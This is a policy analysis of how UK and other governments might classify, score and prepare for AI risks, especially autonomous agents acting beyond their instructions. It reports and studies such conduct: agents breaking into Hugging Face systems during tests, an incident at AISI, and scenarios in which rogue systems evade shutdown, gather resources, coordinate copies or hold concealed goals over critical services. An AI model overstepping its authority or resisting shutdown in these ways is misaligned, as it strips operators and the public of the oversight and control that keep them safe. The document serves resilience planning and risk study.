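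The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's means of oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions, so a criminal hijacking an agent to steal data is not primarily a control incident. A near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

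This definition sets a much lower threshold than the one RAND's researchers use for loss of control. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could qualify even if its operator switches it off a minute later. The definition also extends beyond computer security to agents that move machinery or contact outsiders without permission. Accidents that involve no attacker therefore have their own category, whether or not they harm anyone outside the company.

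The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should give agents only the access they need, run drills, and have a way to stop an agent quickly. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and design their security accordingly. After an incident they should check that containment works before restarting the agent, and notify the government.

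The agencies also want companies to score the severity of each incident, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Inconsistent scores would hinder national ranking. If one company calls an incident minor and another calls a similar one severe, officials cannot add up the reports or see a trend.

### What an emergency planner would need

A loss-of-control scenario would need as much detail as the register's flood scenario, starting with a trigger. The American definition is too broad to trigger a national response by itself. Planners might add a condition, for instance that the agent has disrupted an essential service or that its operator has failed to stop it. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold of this kind.

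*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests an earlier trigger for reporting. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case" for it, and would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. If the developer claimed that an agent could not act outside a closed network, a single outside connection would count as an incident, even if it did no damage. Developers would write the claims themselves, however, so a vague case would produce few reports.

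The scenario must then describe how events unfold. Under the same proposal, a company would have at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to tell the government. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast the disruption spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts by disrupting one organisation and the number affected doubles every six hours. If the company notices after a day, 16 organisations are affected. If it then takes the full 24 hours to report, 256 are affected by the time officials hear about it. Reporting within six hours would cut that to 32. The deadline would matter much less if the disruption spread more slowly, so planners need to agree on a plausible speed before deciding what response they need.

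Planners could borrow from existing entries to describe the harms. The register has an entry for a digital resilience failure, based on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and many of the consequences would be similar, including cancelled operations, failed payments and staff working on paper. Unlike a faulty update, an AI agent might change its behaviour while engineers are repairing the damage, so a reasonable worst case could include services that fail again after their owners have restored them.

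The last element is the capability to respond, and the most detailed British proposals come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In September 2025 the think tank published a report on AI emergencies. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises its four objectives, which follow Britain's approach to biological security:

- anticipation, which requires access to information about threats from frontier AI
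- prevention, through risk management by both government and companies
- preparation, with regular tests of the national response that include the leading AI companies
- response, backed by legal powers to make companies act quickly

The centre argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. TIME reported that the emergencies the centre had in mind included disruption of critical infrastructure and terrorist attacks, so the powers would cover misuse as well as loss of control. The centre also wanted companies to report serious incidents, the proposal that the October measures take up most clearly.

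These powers would have limits. Many of the leading developers are American, and a British minister may struggle to direct engineers in California during a crisis. Restricting access within Britain would be easier to enforce, but if hospitals and banks depended on the model, switching it off could cause a second emergency. The Government Office for Science described this overreliance in 2023, and a good exercise would test whether essential services could work without their AI systems for a few days.

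### Would ordinary security be enough?

Many security specialists think talk of AI escaping human control distracts from basic precautions. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the summer's incidents seriously but objected to the leap from "AI is going to be able to hack everything" to "it's going to kill us all". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour.

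The sceptics also dispute specific predictions. One former Anthropic employee said that people could not unplug an advanced model after release because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need specialised machines, in effect supercomputers, that exist essentially only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He called it "not a credible warning" because it came with no explanation of how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police.

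Tait's argument is strong against a model that copies itself everywhere, but weaker against one that stays in its data centre and acts on other computers from there, as an agent normally does. The operator can still switch off such a model, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

There is also a precedent for software that spreads without human direction. In 2017, the ransomware program WannaCry spread by itself to computers around the world. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped it, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that familiar defences, none of which requires AI, can stop even the fastest attacks. The precedent also gives emergency planners some history from which to estimate how quickly an automated incident might spread.

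The British government accepts much of the sceptics' case, since Narayan himself said that known controls would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He disagrees with them mainly about what comes next. In tests published in May 2026, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. An agent that can complete longer tasks has more time to work without supervision, though it is not necessarily harder to contain, and a control that nobody has tested against the latest models may no longer be adequate. Somani and colleagues had already warned that firewalls and malware detection were essential but "may be insufficient", and that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

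The sceptics are probably right that better security would have stopped the incidents of 2026. But AISI still had an incident, even though it exists to study these dangers and can call on the NCSC for advice. Hartman acknowledges that controls reduce capability and speed, and a company competing with others has a reason to go without them. A risk register also has to allow for known precautions that people fail to take. The British register includes a civil nuclear accident, although the law requires extensive measures to prevent one.

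## Is AI a chronic risk, a driver of other risks or an emergency in its own right?

AI is too broad for any one of these labels. Job losses to AI over several years are a chronic risk, while a hacker who uses AI to attack the power grid makes an existing risk worse. If AI agents spread through computer networks and nobody could quickly stop them, that would be an emergency as the UK's risk register defines one, but the register has no entry for it. The label matters because it determines which officials have to act and what they have to produce.

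### What each label sets in motion

A scored acute risk creates the most work, because it needs an owner, a scenario and scores. The 2025 register also sets out the capabilities responders would need in each scenario. Local resilience forums use the classified assessment behind the register, and the UK government runs a National Exercising Programme to test its plans.

None of this guarantees readiness. Officials had long rated a pandemic among the most serious risks, but the minister admitted in his foreword to the 2025 edition that COVID-19 had shown the country "was not as prepared as it should have been".

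Classifying AI as a chronic risk leads to policy analysis, such as GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures that departments can use to test their plans. But the classification doesn't require anyone to hold an exercise or train a response team.

If AI is a driver, officials adjust other entries, but nobody has to write a scenario in which AI itself is the cause.

The UK already describes AI as both a chronic risk and a driver of other risks, so the current dispute is over whether some AI failures should also appear on the risk matrix.

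### The best case for each

The case for classing AI as a chronic risk is that its harms, such as biased decisions, falling tax revenue and growing distrust of the news, have no clear start and no point at which responders could stand down. The government also classes climate change as chronic, so the label does not imply that ministers think a risk is harmless.

The comparison with climate has a weakness, though. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that most climate scientists agree on which risks matter most, while AI experts do not. An analyst of climate risk can start from an agreed trend, but GO-Science had to write five possible futures for AI, which Aldane describes as ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off with "severe risks".

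Supporters of the "driver" label can point to the principle that planners prepare for the consequences of an emergency, whatever its cause. The UK government maintains national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with those consequences, and they would be just as useful if AI had caused the emergency.

However, this argument would also make much of the register unnecessary. The 2025 edition has four entries for the loss of electricity: a conventional attack, a cyber attack, a regional failure and a national one. Officials separate them because the cause affects how likely the event is, who can prevent it and how engineers restore the supply. The cause matters even more if it is still active. For example, if an AI agent is interfering with water pumps, responders have to stop it as well as supply people with water by tanker.

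The case for listing AI as an acute risk rests on the register's own test, under which a sudden event that needs an emergency response is acute even if a slow trend lies behind it.

In IST's *Q&A* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, say they expect that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly" rather than overnight. A gradual start doesn't necessarily make the risk chronic. The register lists the collapse of a reservoir or dam as an acute risk, although a dam can weaken for decades before it gives way in an afternoon.

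### Four AI failures and the register's test

To belong on the matrix, an AI failure would have to be a discrete event, need an emergency response and do serious harm at a national level. It should also require some planning that existing entries do not cover.

**Job loss** fails at the first step. Even if a million people lost their jobs to AI over two years, that would be about 1,400 people a day, and at no point would anyone call the emergency services. The useful responses are training, benefits and tax changes. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to track job displacement, which suits a problem that builds up slowly. Mass unemployment could still contribute to an emergency such as a riot, but public disorder already has its own entry.

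An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would be an emergency, but it would fit the existing entry for a cyber attack on electricity infrastructure, so AI is a driver of that risk. If AI also made simultaneous attacks on several services more plausible, raising the likelihood score might not be enough, and the risk's owners might have to rewrite their scenarios.

If an AI system running part of the grid made a disastrous mistake, that would be an accident. Janjeva and colleagues argued that the government should rule out autonomous agents for functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. Such a ban would prevent the accident, whereas an entry in the risk register mainly helps people respond to it.

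If hospitals, banks and public services depended on one AI model, its failure everywhere at once would be an emergency in its own right. Digital services can become concentrated in a few companies. According to the UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis, two companies controlled 70–90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that official lists of critical infrastructure still consist mostly of utilities and physical assets, and so miss the danger of a failure at a company on which many sectors rely.

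The existing entry for a digital resilience failure would cover much of this if the model went offline. It fits less well if the model kept running and gave wrong answers. Staff would notice a crash at once, but they might follow bad advice about drug doses or loan applications for days and then have to find and correct every affected decision. Officials might not need a new entry, because some entries already describe variations on their main scenario and a faulty model could be added as one.

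Autonomous agents spreading through networks are the strongest candidate for their own entry. Responders would have to find every running copy, work out what the agents were doing and get help from a developer that might be abroad. Plans for a faulty software update don't cover these tasks. Plans for a cyber attack are more relevant, but they are designed for an attacker whom the police can arrest or a government can deter.

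It is uncertain whether such an event could reach national scale. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a panel of 40 experts assessed how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that summer. The panel found that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents would stay controllable. A register can include a risk this uncertain, since it also includes accidents with a likelihood below 0.2%.

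### How a computer outage got its own entry

Officials can classify a trend as a chronic risk and still score an event that arises from it. In 2025 the UK government listed increasing reliance on digital platforms as a chronic risk, and a year later it added digital resilience failure to its matrix of scored risks.

The government's assessment of a digital outage is very uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood anywhere between 1% and more than 25%, and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five possible scores. The scenario includes the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems.

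However, the government added the entry only after an actual disaster, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) noted that the outage had not been a cyber attack, so the register's cyber entries did not describe it. The Cabinet Office commissioned a review of the lessons. When an MP asked that October how the government would improve its risk assessment in response, Abena Oppong-Asare answered for the Cabinet Office that all risks were "kept under review". The January 2025 edition mentioned the outage in its foreword but still covered only narrower technology failures, such as one at a major bank. The new entry appeared in July 2026.

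The February 2026 answer about AI loss of control, published by Parallel Parliament, used almost the same sentence about keeping risks under review. If the agent incidents of summer 2026 took as long to lead to an entry, it would appear in summer 2028. At the pace AISI measured, models would by then reliably complete cyber tasks about 28 times as long.

Officials could move faster. The UK Government (2026) describes its approach to risk assessment as "agile" in a progress report on its resilience plans, and the register's rules do not require a disaster to happen before a risk is added. The matrix already includes a nationwide power cut, which Britain has never had. In the same month as the new digital entry, the Cabinet Office announced one on interference in the democratic process, another event with a chronic risk, disinformation, behind it.

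### The 2023 criticism and the 2025 answer

Three years earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had objected that the 2023 National Risk Register left AI out of its acute risks, even though the government itself recognised that AI risks were both chronic and acute. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gave AI's potential to worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of acute harm. It welcomed much of that edition, including its greater openness and its longer assessment period for non-malicious risks.

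CLTR also worried about accountability. The 2020 edition briefly described what the government was doing about each risk, but the 2023 edition left out most of these preventive measures and moved directly to response and recovery. CLTR wanted each risk to have a named department or team, deadlines for action and a way to check that the work had been done.

The Chronic Risks Analysis answered some of these points for AI:

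| What CLTR asked for in 2023 | What the 2025 analysis provided for AI |
|---|---|
| Timely assessment of chronic risks | An assessment almost two years later |
| A horizon of 15–25 years | Long-term uncertainties without dates; a suggested exercise that looks 20 years ahead and beyond |
| Extreme risks | A diagram label about bioweapons; nothing on loss of control |
| Links between risks | Links to seven other risks, including cyber attacks and chemical or biological attacks |
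| A named owner | None |
| Actions with deadlines | Examples of existing work, without deadlines |

The analysis was strongest on the links between risks, which suited its method. It could not address the complaint about acute AI risks because it covers only chronic ones. The 2026 requirement for risk owners to show how AI affects their entries partly addresses CLTR's concern about cyber attacks and disinformation. It does less to address accidents that AI causes, unless an existing entry already describes one.

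### A chronic risk with an emergency plan

The government's plans are now hard to reconcile with its classification of AI as a chronic risk. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that when AI agents act beyond their instructions, officials must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. These are the tasks of an emergency service, and an event that requires them is acute by the register's definition.

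In the United States, too, politicians have treated rogue agents as a matter for emergency managers. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, gave evidence to the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

British ministers can reasonably argue that AI can be a chronic risk while a particular AI incident is an emergency, just as climate change is a chronic risk and a flood is an emergency. The 2026 register also came out before the government announced its response plans, and officials may already have a classified scenario.

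But councils can look up a published scenario for a flood and not for an agent incident, so they have less to go on in planning for which services might fail or for how long. Narayan also did not say which of the bodies planning the response would be in charge during an incident. If the government added the risk to the register, it would have to name an owner for it, although that owner would not necessarily command the response.

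### Splitting AI as climate and floods are split

The government already divides climate change between its two systems. It analyses the long-term trend as a chronic risk, and it scores coastal, river and surface-water flooding as three separate events. It then uses the trend to plan for those events. In England, 6.3 million properties are at risk of flooding, and the 2026 guide warns that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050.

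Officials could do the same with AI. Job losses and declining trust would stay in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and AI-assisted attacks would stay in the existing entries. A faulty model would become a variation on the digital failure scenario, and uncontrolled agents would get a new entry. This would take more work than it did for climate, because floods were a familiar danger long before global warming became a concern, whereas officials would have to write the agent scenario from scratch.

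A split would also bring back double counting, because a hospital shutdown caused by an agent could be counted in both the cyber entry and the agent entry. Officials could separate the two by asking whether a person had told the agent to attack. They would sometimes get this wrong early in an incident, but a register is for planning, and planners can specify whether a person gave the order when they write the scenario.

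The more serious objection to splitting AI across the register is that the entries could have different owners, none of them responsible for the model that connects them. Janjeva and colleagues traced AI risks to three stages: design and training, first use, and long-term spread through society. A training flaw could reach the power grid, the banks and the job market through the same product. The researchers argued that it may be impossible to predict every risk a general-purpose system will create in each sector, so governments also need rules for how companies develop and first release it. Splitting AI across the register would help hospitals and councils prepare for its failures, but the government would still need someone to deal with the developer before those failures happened.

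## Can these methods score a fast-changing risk with no track record?

The British method can score AI risks. In 2025 Australian researchers used it to score five AI threats for likelihood and impact. It is less clear how much those scores mean, because the method works best for dangers that change slowly and have happened before. The UK government has fixed some of the method's weaknesses since the pandemic and plans further changes from 2027.

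### Scores that go out of date

The last two editions of the register came out 18 months apart, and their likelihoods cover two or five years. AI can change a great deal in any of these periods.

AISI measures part of that change by giving models hacking tasks and estimating how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Other measurements give slower rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, using a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months.

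If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months (between registers) | Growth in 2 years (malicious risks) | Growth in 5 years (other risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (AISI, February 2026, rounded) | 12-fold | 28-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 9-fold | 19-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 5-fold | 8-fold | 181-fold |

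AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 28-fold increase would extend that to about a full working day, and a 4,096-fold increase to roughly six months of full-time work. The five-year column also depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, enough to change the five-year result more than twentyfold.

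A model that can work for twice as long will not necessarily do twice as much harm. AISI's tasks are self-contained puzzles, while a real attack also depends on the defences, on what the target controls, and usually on somebody wanting to carry it out. Progress can also come in jumps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest test network, while the two newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run they completed.

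The trend may not last, either. AISI based it on a small number of models and only six tasks of eight hours or more, and says the curve is not a prediction. So far, though, the surprises have been models improving faster than expected. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly.

Past growth is better evidence than any extrapolation. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks leading models can complete with about 50% success grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. An official who estimated a two-year likelihood in March 2024 would have seen task length grow about 180-fold within that period.

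A likelihood score can account for a growing danger because assessors don't have to treat every year as equally risky. Suppose the rate of some AI accident starts at 1% a year. If the rate stays the same, the chance of an accident over five years is about 4.9%, which scores 3. If the rate doubles every year, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 31/ln 2), or about 36%, which scores 5. But with doubling, more than three-quarters of the accumulated risk falls in the last two years, which are the hardest to forecast.

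The government tries to keep up with fast-changing risks through a "dynamic" process that lets officials revise a risk whenever they need to. If they reviewed AI's effects every six months, task length would grow about 2.3-fold between reviews at AISI's rate, instead of 12-fold between registers.

HM Government listed key changes to 11 risks between the 2023 and 2025 editions, but only three received new scores: conventional attacks on infrastructure, disruption to oil trade routes, and African swine fever. Officials rewrote the scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport without changing their scores. The 2026 edition added several new digital risks. Three weeks before it came out, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away,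 warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Local resilience forums can use the classified assessment between public editions, but most businesses have to wait for the next public edition. The UK government also gives a risk priority for a national exercise if, for example, a revision substantially raises its assessed impact.

### Nothing above 1,000 deaths

The top impact score covers any death toll from 1,001 to many millions. If officials continued the fivefold steps of the lower bands, they would need 11 bands instead of five to reach the whole UK population.

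The missing bands can put risks in the wrong order. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while a 20% chance of 1,500 deaths amounts to 300. Both risks score 5 for impact, but the first scores 1 for likelihood and the second scores 4, so the second ranks much higher on the matrix despite having fewer expected deaths.

This is a particular problem for AI because much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcomes could be. GO-Science concluded in June 2026 that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene.

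Officials have responded by changing who manages the gravest risks, but they have not changed the scale. The Cabinet Office now helps lead planning for nationwide emergencies, such as pandemics and power cuts. It has also written an operational plan for each risk it considers catastrophic, according to the UK government.

The open-ended top band is reasonable for emergency responders. Once a disaster needs every available ambulance, they have no more to send, whatever its score. But theband is a serious flaw for prevention, because a ministry deciding how much to spend on avoiding a disaster needs to know whether it could kill thousands of people or millions.

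### What the worst-case rule leaves out

Before scoring a risk, officials discard its "highly unlikely extremes". The UK government argues that this keeps preparations proportionate. Without such a rule, officials could keep enlarging any flood scenario until it covered half the country.

For some risks, however, most of the expected harm comes from the most extreme outcomes. Suppose an AI failure has a 10% chance of killing 100 people, a 1% chance of killing 10,000 and a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. These outcomes contribute 10, 100 and 1,000 expected deaths, so discarding the last one removes 90% of the expected harm. The figures are invented, and anyone who thinks the worst outcome is impossible would lose nothing by leaving it out, but the rule excludes it without requiring anyone to argue that it is impossible.

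The rule also has no published cut-off. Intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" to mean 5–25%, but it can't mean that here, because the register includes scenarios with a likelihood below 0.2%. Departments therefore have to use their own judgement, and two of them could choose very different cut-offs.

COVID-19 exposed a related weakness. Planners had assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the reliance on single worst-case scenarios and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. In 2021, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks had criticised the whole risk assessment process as too centralised and secretive.

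The government has accepted part of this criticism. It now plans for all five routes by which a pandemic disease could spread, and the Cabinet Office says its current review of the method will consider using several scenarios for each risk. Using several would suit AI well, because a faulty medical model and an agent spreading through computer networks would need very different responses. It would not solve the problem of extremes, though, unless officials included at least one extreme scenario.

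### Likelihood without past cases

A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how departments used to produce their scores. Once they had agreed on a worst-case scenario, the Cabinet Office sent them a spreadsheet to fill in with the scenario's likelihood and impacts. They could consult decades of records when scoring floods, but would have almost nothing to consult for an AI catastrophe.

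A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in n years and its yearly chance has stayed the same, the highest yearly chance consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). ChatGPT came out about four years ago, and four years without a national AI catastrophe would be consistent with a yearly chance of up to 53%. A constant yearly chance is also a poor assumption for AI.

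Even 70 years without an event would lower that limit only to about 4% a year, so officials can seldom assess a rare disaster from history alone. For a national power cut, engineers can study how the grid works and which failures would bring it down. Assessors of AI lack a comparable model of how a misbehaving system would lead to a national emergency. AISI's tests can provide evidence about some of the steps, such as whether a model can break into a network.

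The UK government guards against bad estimates mainly by having experts challenge them. The inquiry document lists ten groups of experts, on subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards and human welfare, but none specifically on AI. The panels the government has named since then are mostly organised by type of harm, such as economic damage or disruption to essential services. These experts can judge the effects of a week without hospital computers, but may be less able to judge how likely an AI system is to cause it.

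American officials have had similar trouble. Federal agencies had to assess the risks of AI to infrastructure such as water and energy, but the US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2024 that their guidance did not require them to fully measure the probability of an attack or the harm it could do.

One possible solution is to rely less on likelihood. In 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the British method, began working with the government to test an alternative. This method would compare the impact of a wider range of scenarios with the country's ability to respond to them. Officials could assess AI this way without assigning it a probability. But an almost impossible disaster that nobody has prepared for could rank above a likely one that the country is poorly prepared for, so officials would still need a rough idea of likelihood before spending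 much money.

### Neither an attack nor an accident

Britain has one procedure for attacks and another for accidents, and neither fits very well when an AI agent breaks into a hospital network without being told to.

An assessor who looked for an attacker's intent could conclude that there was no threat, because no person intends the harm, even though the agent may have the capability and the hospital may be vulnerable. For an accident, assessors rely on data and models of how things fail. But unlike a worn-out pump, an agent may try another route into a network when the first one fails.

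Whether assessors treat an incident as an attack or an accident can by itself change its score. If an incident has a 1.5% chance of happening each year, the chance is about 3% over the two years used for attacks, which scores 3, and about 7.3% over the five years used for accidents, which scores 4.

The government has not publicly said which procedure it would use. Its definitions suggest the one for accidents, since nobody means to cause harm. But it gives attacks a shorter period because they change quickly, and AI agents do too.

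Assessors could combine the methods by keeping the questions about capability and vulnerability and replacing the one about intent with an estimate of how often AI agents take serious actions that nobody asked for. The near-miss reports that British ministers are considering would provide evidence for that estimate. Officials could then give the likelihood over both two and five years.

### Australia tries the British method

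The Australian exercise offers a practical test of the method. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats:

- **unreliable agents**, which make things up or are not competent at the tasks people give them
- **unauthorised behaviour**, in which an agent pursues goals its user did not set or exceeds its authority
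- **misuse of open-weight models**, after someone removes their safeguards or adds dangerous abilities
- **access to dangerous capabilities**, such as help with cyber attacks or with biological and other weapons
- **loss of control**, in which a laboratory's model copies itself, improves itself or gets past containment

For each threat, the experts estimated the chance that it would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. They defined this as more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic costs. They then estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened.

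Access to dangerous capabilities ranked as the top priority. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50%, with 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of economic damage a year. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%. Australia has no national risk assessment, so the researchers compared the results with Britain's. They concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences, and that all five threats exceeded traditional dangers such as a terrorist attack on public transport. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of the experts considered the government's current measures inadequate.

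These results show that experts can fill in the British scales without past cases. The comparison with a pandemic is much less reliable, because British officials estimate the likelihood of one specified worst-case scenario, whereas the Australian percentages cover any harm above a low threshold. The 10–20% estimate is for a loss of control that costs at least A$20 million, which could be far less harmful than a pandemic. A fair comparison would require a separate estimate for a severe loss of control, which would almost certainly be lower.

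The threshold also treats very different events alike, because either deaths or costs are enough to meet it. A software failure could cost a large company A$20 million without injuring anybody. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey of experts, has the same problem with a much higher threshold. It found at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 AI risk domains, but gave both a million deaths and a US$100 billion loss as examples of catastrophe.

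The Australians assessed every threat over five years, while British officials would assess malicious ones over two. If the risk is the same every year, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which would lower the likelihood score for access to dangerous capabilities from 5 to 4. If the risk is growing, the two-year chance is even lower.

The choice of experts may also have affected the scores. Specialists in AI and its governance know the subject, but they may be more worried about it than other experts. They scored only AI, while different people had scored the British pandemic and terrorism risks, so the two groups may have used the scales differently. The Strategist gives ranges for the whole group and does not show how far individual experts disagreed. A range of 10–20% could reflect broad agreement, or a compromise between people who thought loss of control almost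 impossible and people who expected it.

The five threats also overlap. Modifying an open-weight model to help design a weapon would fall under both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities, so adding the results together would count the same risk twice.

Most of these problems are straightforward to fix. The researchers made their method, definitions and test scenarios available so that regulators and security agencies could repeat the exercise. A second round could use specific scenarios, include emergency planners and publish every expert's answers anonymously. It could also have the same people score a pandemic and a power cut, which would show whether they rate every risk highly, not just AI.

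### Five futures without probabilities

On 15 June 2026, GO-Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 without assigning a likelihood to any of them. The office treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain, meaning that more data and calculation cannot resolve the uncertainty.

The method dates from 2023, when the office consulted more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties about AI and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

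| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Control and misuse | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Some agents misbehave; defences mostly keep up with attacks | Losses mainly in junior and routine work |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028, while open models nearly catch up | Attackers outpace defenders; rogue systems cause service outages | Significant layoffs in exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Continues rapidly | Systems mostly safe, after earlier incidents led to better safeguards | Overall unemployment stable |
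| Transformation Economy | Continues rapidly | Systems generally safe, but serious misuse persists | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical services | Widespread losses |

In the Open Frontier scenario, people lose control of some AI systems even though progress slows down. These rogue systems gather resources, evade shutdown and coordinate large numbers of copies. Officials therefore cannot assume that the danger will disappear if AI progress stalls.

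GO-Science chose not to give likelihoods for its scenarios. Percentages would be hard to interpret anyway, because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The future could combine parts of several, or move from one to another. The office also assumed no new action by the British government, so that departments could test different policies against the same background. Because of that assumption, the scenarios are not forecasts of what is likely to happen.

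The scenarios are better than the register at showing how job losses, security and international rivalry might affect one another. They are much less useful for local emergency planning or for dividing a budget.

Officials could combine the two approaches by scoring the same risk under different scenarios. For example, a department might estimate a 4% chance of a serious cyber attack on the water supply over two years if the world were heading towards Slow Burn, and a 20% chance if it were heading towards Open Frontier. Those estimates would give likelihood scores of 3 and 4. Planners would then know that the score depended partly on the pace at which open models were catching up, and could revise it if that pace changed.

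## How far do official rankings differ from expert and forecaster estimates?

Forecasters and AI specialists have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but governments do not score it. On the British scale, most of these estimates would translate to a likelihood score of 1 or 2 out of 5, with the maximum score for impact. This would place AI near civil nuclear accidents and well below pandemics. A few estimates are far higher, and the range is too wide to give AI a single clear ranking.

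### The tournament of 2022

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war and AI. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers.

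The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median answers, with the superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons alongside:

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
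| Nuclear weapons: superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |

The median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole.

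A 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers covered many more people in much less depth. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years at 5%, according to the EA Crux Project's evidence summary, *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. The mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high answers.

### Newer panels and surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from FRI's standing panel of 339 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth round, held in May and June 2026. That round kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, but asked respondents to assume a particular pace of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI is still only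 a capable assistant by then, and at 1% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under the same assumptions about 2030, the median estimates of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% and 10%.

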